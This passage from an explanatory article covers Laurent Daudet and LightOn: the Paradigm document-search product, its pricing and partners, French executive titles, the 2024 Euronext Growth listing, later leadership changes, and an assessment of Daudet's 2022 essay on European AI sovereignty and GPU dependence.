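4. The model writes an answer from them, and the employee can open the source to check it.

This is much cheaper than retraining the model whenever a document changes. But if the search misses the right passage, the model lacks the information it needs, so search quality matters as much as model quality. Paradigm can run Alfred or another model. Later versions added agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as preparing a reply to a call for tenders.

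Customers can install Paradigm in a private cloud, on servers in their own building or on servers with no internet connection. In these setups, LightOn cannot see the questions or answers unless the customer allows it. LightOn also hosts a simpler version in an outside cloud. The aerospace group Safran tried the hosted version on non-confidential research documents and planned to move to its own servers afterwards.

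A direct customer usually begins with a trial of one to three months, then pays for installation and an annual licence. LightOn expected contracts to be worth tens to hundreds of thousands of euros. The customer also pays for the GPUs. LightOn also sells through partners, mainly Orange Business and the computer maker HPE, which buy multi-year licences and offer Paradigm to their own clients. A separate product, Forge, is a set of tools for organisations that want to build or adapt a model themselves. A Forge contract can bring in several million euros, but the income is irregular, and by 2024 LightOn was moving away from Forge towards licences.

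Most evidence of how well Paradigm works comes from LightOn, which sells it. *L'IA générative clé en main pour les entreprises*, a 2024 investor presentation by LightOn, reports time savings of 85% to 90% at the Île-de-France regional council, where IT staff used Paradigm to search technical documentation. The presentation does not explain how the company measured these savings. The council's technology chief did say the council was considering a wider rollout.

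### One job with several titles

Daudet was still chief technology officer when he gave his November lecture, and he managed research that combined machine learning, optics, electronics and software. The pay tables in the registration document list him as *directeur général* and Carron as *président* for 2022 and 2023. LightOn's team page from July 2024, *Livrer une GenAI inégalée aux entreprises*, gives them the same titles and lists Iacopo Poli, who had joined as an intern in 2017, as chief technology officer.

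The English titles are confusing because the rank of a *directeur général* depends on the type of company. LightOn was then a *société par actions simplifiée* (SAS), which must have a president and may also have a *directeur général*, whose powers depend largely on the company's statutes. For its listing, LightOn became a *société anonyme* (SA), in which the *directeur général* is the chief executive. A *directeur général* who also chairs the board is called the *président-directeur général*, and any deputies are *directeurs généraux délégués*.

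According to the October 2024 registration document, Carron was to become *président-directeur général* and Daudet *directeur général délégué*, legally Carron's deputy, on the day the regulator approved the share prospectus. According to LightOn (2024), the regulator approved it on 7 November 2024.

| Period | Daudet's French office | English titles in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to about 2021 | None known | Chief technology officer |
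| By 2022 to 7 November 2024 | *Directeur général* of an SAS | Co-CEO |
| 7 November 2024 to 31 August 2025 | *Directeur général délégué* of an SA | Co-CEO, deputy CEO, managing director |
| Since 1 September 2025 | Board member | President of the Strategic Council, board member |

Biographies and the press used the title "co-CEO" from 2023 to 2025, but it has no exact equivalent in French company law. LightOn (2024) still called Daudet and Carron "co-CEOs and co-founders" in an English press release of 8 November 2024, the day after Daudet was due to become deputy. By July 2025 the company's investor page listed Carron as chairman and CEO and gave Daudet two titles, "Deputy CEO" in the heading of his biography and "Managing Director" in the text below it. "Deputy CEO" is the better translation of his office at that time.

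The title "co-CEO" did have some basis in pay and ownership. Carron and Daudet were to receive the same fixed salary, €150,000 a year, and the same maximum bonus once the company changed its legal form. Before the listing, Carron owned 21.9% of the company and Daudet 20.8%, while Gigan and Krzakala had 8.3% each. LightOn had previously paid Daudet less than Carron (€25,500 against €95,500 in 2023), but he was on secondment from Université Paris Cité, which continued to pay his professor's salary.

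### The listing on Euronext Growth

LightOn's shares began trading on 26 November 2024 on Euronext Growth Paris, a market for smaller companies with lighter rules than the main exchange. The company raised €11.9 million by selling new shares at €10.35 each, a price that valued it at about €62 million, according to LightOn (2024). Investors had asked for 1.5 times as many shares as it first offered. At the sale price, Daudet's 1,008,000 shares were worth about €10.4 million, though the founders had promised not to sell for 360 days.

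The company called this the first stock market listing of a generative AI company in Europe, and Daudet repeats the claim in his slides. In later press releases, LightOn claimed only to be the first European generative AI company listed on Euronext Growth.

LightOn was a very small business with an ambitious plan. In the first half of 2024, it had revenue of about €0.6 million and lost about €2.1 million. It aimed for about €6 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of contracts in force) by the end of 2025, and told investors to expect about €40 million in revenue in 2027.

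### Leaving operations

On 27 August 2025 LightOn announced that Daudet would give up his operational roles on 1 September. He would keep his board seat and chair a new Strategic Council to guide the company's long-term direction. LightOn (2025) named no other members of the council, describing them only as "high-level experts".

Daudet gave two reasons for stepping down. He was convinced that LightOn had to adapt even faster and needed a clear direction in a field that kept changing. He also wanted to return to academia and focus his work for the company on "anticipating disruptions and major industry challenges" in the medium and long term. His term as deputy chief executive was due to run until 2028, but he left the post after less than ten months. The announcement gives no sign of a disagreement, but companies rarely mention one in such announcements.

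Three months later, on 3 December 2025, he spoke at a quantum computing workshop organised by IT4Innovations, the Czech supercomputing centre. His title slide lists him as a co-founder of LightOn and a professor at Université Paris Cité. He called the talk a "(non-linear) entrepreneurial journey from optical computing to AI agents". Near the end, he returned to the optical training experiments under the words "Back to the lab".

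The company he had left was growing, but far more slowly than planned. LightOn's *FY 2025 Revenue up by 54%* (2026) reports revenue of €1.7 million for 2025. Sales of Paradigm licences had almost tripled, but annual recurring revenue was €1.9 million, less than a third of the target. LightOn blamed long sales cycles and a shortage of GPUs, which delayed customers who wanted their own machines. It responded with a hybrid version in which customers keep their data and use GPUs that LightOn runs in a French data centre.

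On 9 July 2026 Carron resigned as chairman, chief executive and board member, and the board split his job between Jean-Philippe Baert and Marie de Lauzon, according to LightOn (2026). Baert, who had spent more than 30 years in business software, including at Salesforce, became chief executive. De Lauzon, an independent board member since the listing, became chair and named stronger sales as the priority. Baert's French title, *directeur général*, is the one Daudet held in 2022, but in an SA it means that he runs the company.

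Revenue continued to grow, rising 51% in the first half of 2026, according to the company announcements listed by Euronext (2026). The same list includes a renewed bond financing of up to €4 million in September and, on 13 October, the launch of LightOn Suite, a platform for building AI applications on company data.

On 7 October 2026, LightOn's *Investors* page still listed Daudet as a member of the board and of both its committees, one for audit and one for nominations and pay. The page did not mention the Strategic Council, so the council may no longer be active. The December 2025 talk is the latest dated evidence of his work as a professor.

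## What Daudet has argued about European AI

Daudet was involved in public policy before LightOn existed. From 2012 to 2017 he co-led the higher education and research working group at Terra Nova, a centre-left French think tank, according to the author's note to his essay *Cloud souverain* (2022). The essay is his longest known statement on European AI. It is about AI sovereignty, the ability of a state, region or organisation to run AI without depending on foreign suppliers.

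### The 2022 essay

Terra Nova's online review, La Grande Conversation, published the essay on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Daudet was replying to Thomas Reynaud, the head of the French telecoms group Iliad, who had called ten days earlier for European sovereignty over data and cloud computing (the rental of computers over the internet). Daudet agreed that Europe was becoming more dependent on foreign cloud companies, mainly American but also Chinese. He supported a sovereign European cloud and a "Buy European Act", presumably a law to favour European suppliers in public purchasing. But he wanted the debate to pay more attention to the machines that AI needs. His argument has five steps:

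1. Large language models will automate office work at every level, from the intern to the chief executive.
2. The most powerful models need top-end GPUs, and ordinary servers cannot replace them.
3. European cloud companies do not offer these GPUs, although the three big American ones have had them for two years.
4. A European company with large models therefore has to run them on an American cloud, as LightOn does for its customers.
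5. A sovereign European cloud must include such GPUs, or it will exclude the most advanced and valuable AI.

Daudet wrote that AI had changed more in three years than in the previous decade. Models could already draft, summarise and analyse text, and he expected the next generation to plan and reason. Microsoft and Google were adding them to their office software, which let them analyse any data that passed through it. A European company that let AI do its office work might therefore give an American supplier access to its files. Daudet did not estimate how many jobs would change, and he cited press articles rather than studies.

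Cloud companies can treat much of their computing power as a commodity, with one server as good as another. Daudet argued that this was no longer true for AI, where the hardware that mattered was two Nvidia GPUs, the A100 from 2020 and the H100 from 2022. His example was BLOOM, the open model with 176 billion parameters that LightOn had helped build. The French state had paid the equivalent of several million euros to train it on the Jean Zay supercomputer, but Daudet wrote that the finished model was too big to run on French clouds.

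A rough calculation shows why. At two bytes per parameter, BLOOM takes up 352 gigabytes. The larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so five can hold the model, and a standard server has eight. It would take at least 15 mid-range cards with 24 gigabytes each, usually spread over two or more servers. The servers would have to exchange intermediate results over a network for every word the model generated, which is slow. The essay does not mention LightOn's own processor, the OPU, which could not have run BLOOM either.

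Daudet thought mid-range servers made sense for European cloud companies. They faced strong competition, and he accepted Reynaud's point that 20% of the possible range of services covers 80% of customers' needs. But he found the idea of building a sovereign cloud on the same principle incomprehensible. He also wanted to avoid the missteps of Gaia-X, a European project to connect cloud services through common standards.

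Daudet thought the problem was technically easy to solve because it mainly required buying hardware. His financial argument is weaker. He admitted that the extra cost was significant but wrote that growing demand would adjust to the prices. He gave no figures for either. A cloud company that buys expensive GPUs needs customers quickly, before newer chips make those GPUs less attractive, and customers who already use an American cloud may have little reason to move.

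### How the essay has aged

European cloud providers later acquired the missing hardware. In September 2023, ten months after the essay, Reynaud's group announced that it had bought 1,016 H100s for its cloud subsidiary, Scaleway. OVHcloud, the other large French provider, began offering A100s and H100s at around the same time. LightOn now runs GPUs in a French data centre for customers who do not have their own. The third step of Daudet's argument is therefore out of date, and he was right that Europe could close this particular gap by buying machines.

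But having the machines in Europe did not move LightOn off American clouds. In October 2024 it still listed Google's cloud and Amazon Web Services as its main cloud suppliers. LightOn told investors that it chose such providers for their stronger security guarantees. Price and convenience may also have mattered, since Daudet had called LightOn's American provider "extremely efficient" in 2022.

Smaller models have also weakened the second step. The summer 2024 version of LightOn's Alfred could fit on one of the mid-range cards that Daudet had considered inadequate. Training and the biggest models still require many top-end GPUs. For searching a company's documents, though, the hardware ordinarily offered in Europe in 2022 might have been good enough for LightOn's 2024 product.

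The essay also predicted that search engines as people had known them for twenty years would probably be replaced within one or two years, or by November 2024 at the latest, by a new generation that understood the context of a request much better. Google began placing AI-written summaries above its results in the United States in May 2024, and OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT that October. But Google still showed its list of links and still handled about nine in ten web searches. In 2025 it added a conversational mode alongside the existing one. Daudet was right about the direction of the change but expected it to go further and faster than it did. His prediction about reasoning was more accurate. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering, in September 2024.

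### Data, costs and neutrality

Daudet's other known arguments come from interviews about LightOn. He had a commercial interest in all of them and in the essay, because LightOn needed GPUs and used sovereignty as a selling point. In its 2024 registration document, LightOn says data sovereignty and technological independence set it apart and matter to some customers.

The company, however, uses the word differently from Daudet's essay, which was about whether Europe could run advanced AI without American clouds. LightOn promises each customer control of its data, a choice of where the servers are, and an open model it can inspect. A customer, such as a bank in New York, can gain this kind of control without Europe becoming any more independent.

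Privacy is the better of the two arguments that Daudet made to Orange. He said that competing tools did not let clients control the security and governance of their data, which he considered critical in banking, insurance, technology and healthcare. Installing Paradigm on the customer's own machines avoids this problem. It also reduces exposure to the American Cloud Act of 2018, which lets US authorities demand data from American cloud companies even when the servers are abroad. *Quelle souveraineté numérique ?* (Lemoine, 2023), a reply to both Reynaud and Daudet, reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 71% of the French cloud market in 2021.

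Steve Jarrett, the head of AI at Orange, gave some outside evidence of demand when he told Reuters that some customers preferred to run models in an Orange data centre rather than a public cloud, either because of government rules or by choice. Orange sells LightOn's software, so it is not neutral, but it deals with these customers directly. The privacy argument also applies to any other model that a customer can download and install, including Llama 3. Since August 2025 that has included some models from OpenAI, the company with which Daudet was contrasting LightOn.

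His second argument was about cost. He told Orange that businesses using ChatGPT could not predict their monthly bill, whereas LightOn sold a software licence. This comparison is fair for services that charge by use, but less so for those that charge a fixed fee per employee. A predictable bill can also be higher. For example, if a licence and the machines cost €100,000 a year and a cloud service charged two cents a question (both invented prices), the two would cost the same at five million questions a year. A firm whose 1,000 employees each asked ten questions a day on 220 working days would ask 2.2 million, which would cost €44,000 in the cloud. The local system becomes cheaper only if employees use it a lot, and the firm has to buy the machines before it knows whether they will.

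Daudet's third argument was geopolitical. In late November 2024, the week LightOn listed on the stock market, he told Reuters that the company wanted to expand in the Middle East and was looking at Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and their neighbours (Vifflin and Marchandon, *France's LightOn targets secure AI growth in Europe and Middle East*). He said being European was useful there because "it allows us to be neutral in the war of the giants", meaning the Americans and the Chinese. He also cited the difficulty of competing with much larger companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

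A Gulf government might well prefer a French supplier for political reasons, and LightOn had already worked in the region. But only part of the product was independent of the United States. Alfred used an American base model and ran on American chips. At the time, exporters needed a licence from Washington to sell the most advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia or the Emirates, so a customer there who chose French software might still have to wait for American permission to get the hardware.

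### Dependence on American chips

The same difficulty applies in Europe. LightOn told investors that two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, made essentially all GPUs, and that it might be unable to train its models under good conditions if they stopped selling them in Europe, by choice or under orders. Daudet knew about this kind of risk in 2022, when he showed how important GPUs were by pointing out that the United States had just restricted exports of the best ones to China, as it does with military equipment. The essay does not address the fact that the United States can also withhold GPUs from Europe, or that a sovereign cloud full of Nvidia GPUs would not change this.

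The possibility became more concrete in January 2025, when the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to several EU countries, including Poland and Portugal but not France. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

Running models locally still reduces some kinds of dependence. A server that a company already owns keeps working if exports stop, and if it has no internet connection, no foreign supplier can remotely switch off the service or collect the data. A customer of an American cloud has neither protection. But if exports stopped, the company would later have trouble getting more chips or replacements. Daudet's arguments are therefore much stronger on control of data than on Europe's independence in hardware.

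People who have since taken up the question disagree about how much independence Europe needs. The essayist and entrepreneur Philippe Lemoine thought Reynaud and Daudet disagreed about how far it should extend, whether to the ownership of cloud companies, to their software, or to the graphics chips as well. He thought neither had said enough about what sovereignty was supposed to defend. Lemoine rejected an entirely home-grown cloud and preferred hybrid systems. In the most ambitious version, a customer would split its data among several providers so that none held a meaningful set and only the customer could reassemble it. This would protect the data without requiring every supplier to be European, but it would do nothing about the supply of chips.

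The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri, 2025) called total technological independence an "illusory quest". It recommended using the resources of the big American companies while Europe built its own abilities, and saw the best opportunities in adapting models to particular industries, which is close to what LightOn does. By contrast, a speaker in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, told the economy minister in 2026 that sovereignty required control of the whole chain, from talent and electricity to computers, chips and models. By that standard, neither LightOn's products nor the cloud Daudet proposed would be sovereign.

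### Regulation and risk

Daudet has said little in public about how governments should regulate AI. His only known remarks are in the 2022 essay, though he may have made others in talks or broadcasts without a transcript. Apart from the Buy European Act, he wrote of an "absolute necessity" for better privacy rules, because language models are better than earlier software at combining information from different sources. He also mentioned the importance of AI for defence and intelligence, and the environmental impact of running large models for billions of people. He proposed no specific rule on any of these issues.

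Daudet comes closest to discussing catastrophic risk in a passing remark. After describing what the models could do, he wrote that this was not the science fiction of HAL or the Terminator, both murderous machines in films, but the start of a major technological upheaval, "for better and for worse". The passage is about work and business, and it is too short to show whether he found the films' scenarios far-fetched or only wanted readers to take the economic effects seriously.

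Daudet has made no known statement on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In June 2023 more than 150 business leaders and researchers signed an open letter, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), against the version the European Parliament had just adopted. They argued that it would regulate general-purpose models heavily whatever their use, and would drive companies and investors out of Europe. They wanted the law to set broad principles and leave the details to a body of experts. The signatories included three founders of Mistral, the chief executive of Orange and the chairman of Safran, but not Daudet or anyone else from LightOn. The absence of his signature is not evidence of his opinion, since he may have disagreed with the letter, preferred to stay out of the dispute or never received it.

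Daudet also gave an interview to Euronext, the stock exchange operator, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Euronext's notice for the interview, *LightOn*, gives the topics as LightOn's history, AI in business and finance, and the company's stock market listing. The topics do not include regulation or safety, though he may have discussed them anyway.

LightOn warned in its registration document, which Carron signed, that complying with the AI Act could raise its costs, require more staff and limit the markets it could enter. Fines could reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. The company also said it was in contact with French and European organisations about the EU's new AI Office, and was trying to get the interests of European AI companies taken into account when the law was applied. Daudet was one of LightOn's two top executives at the time and probably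 knew of these efforts, but there is no record of his own view of the law.
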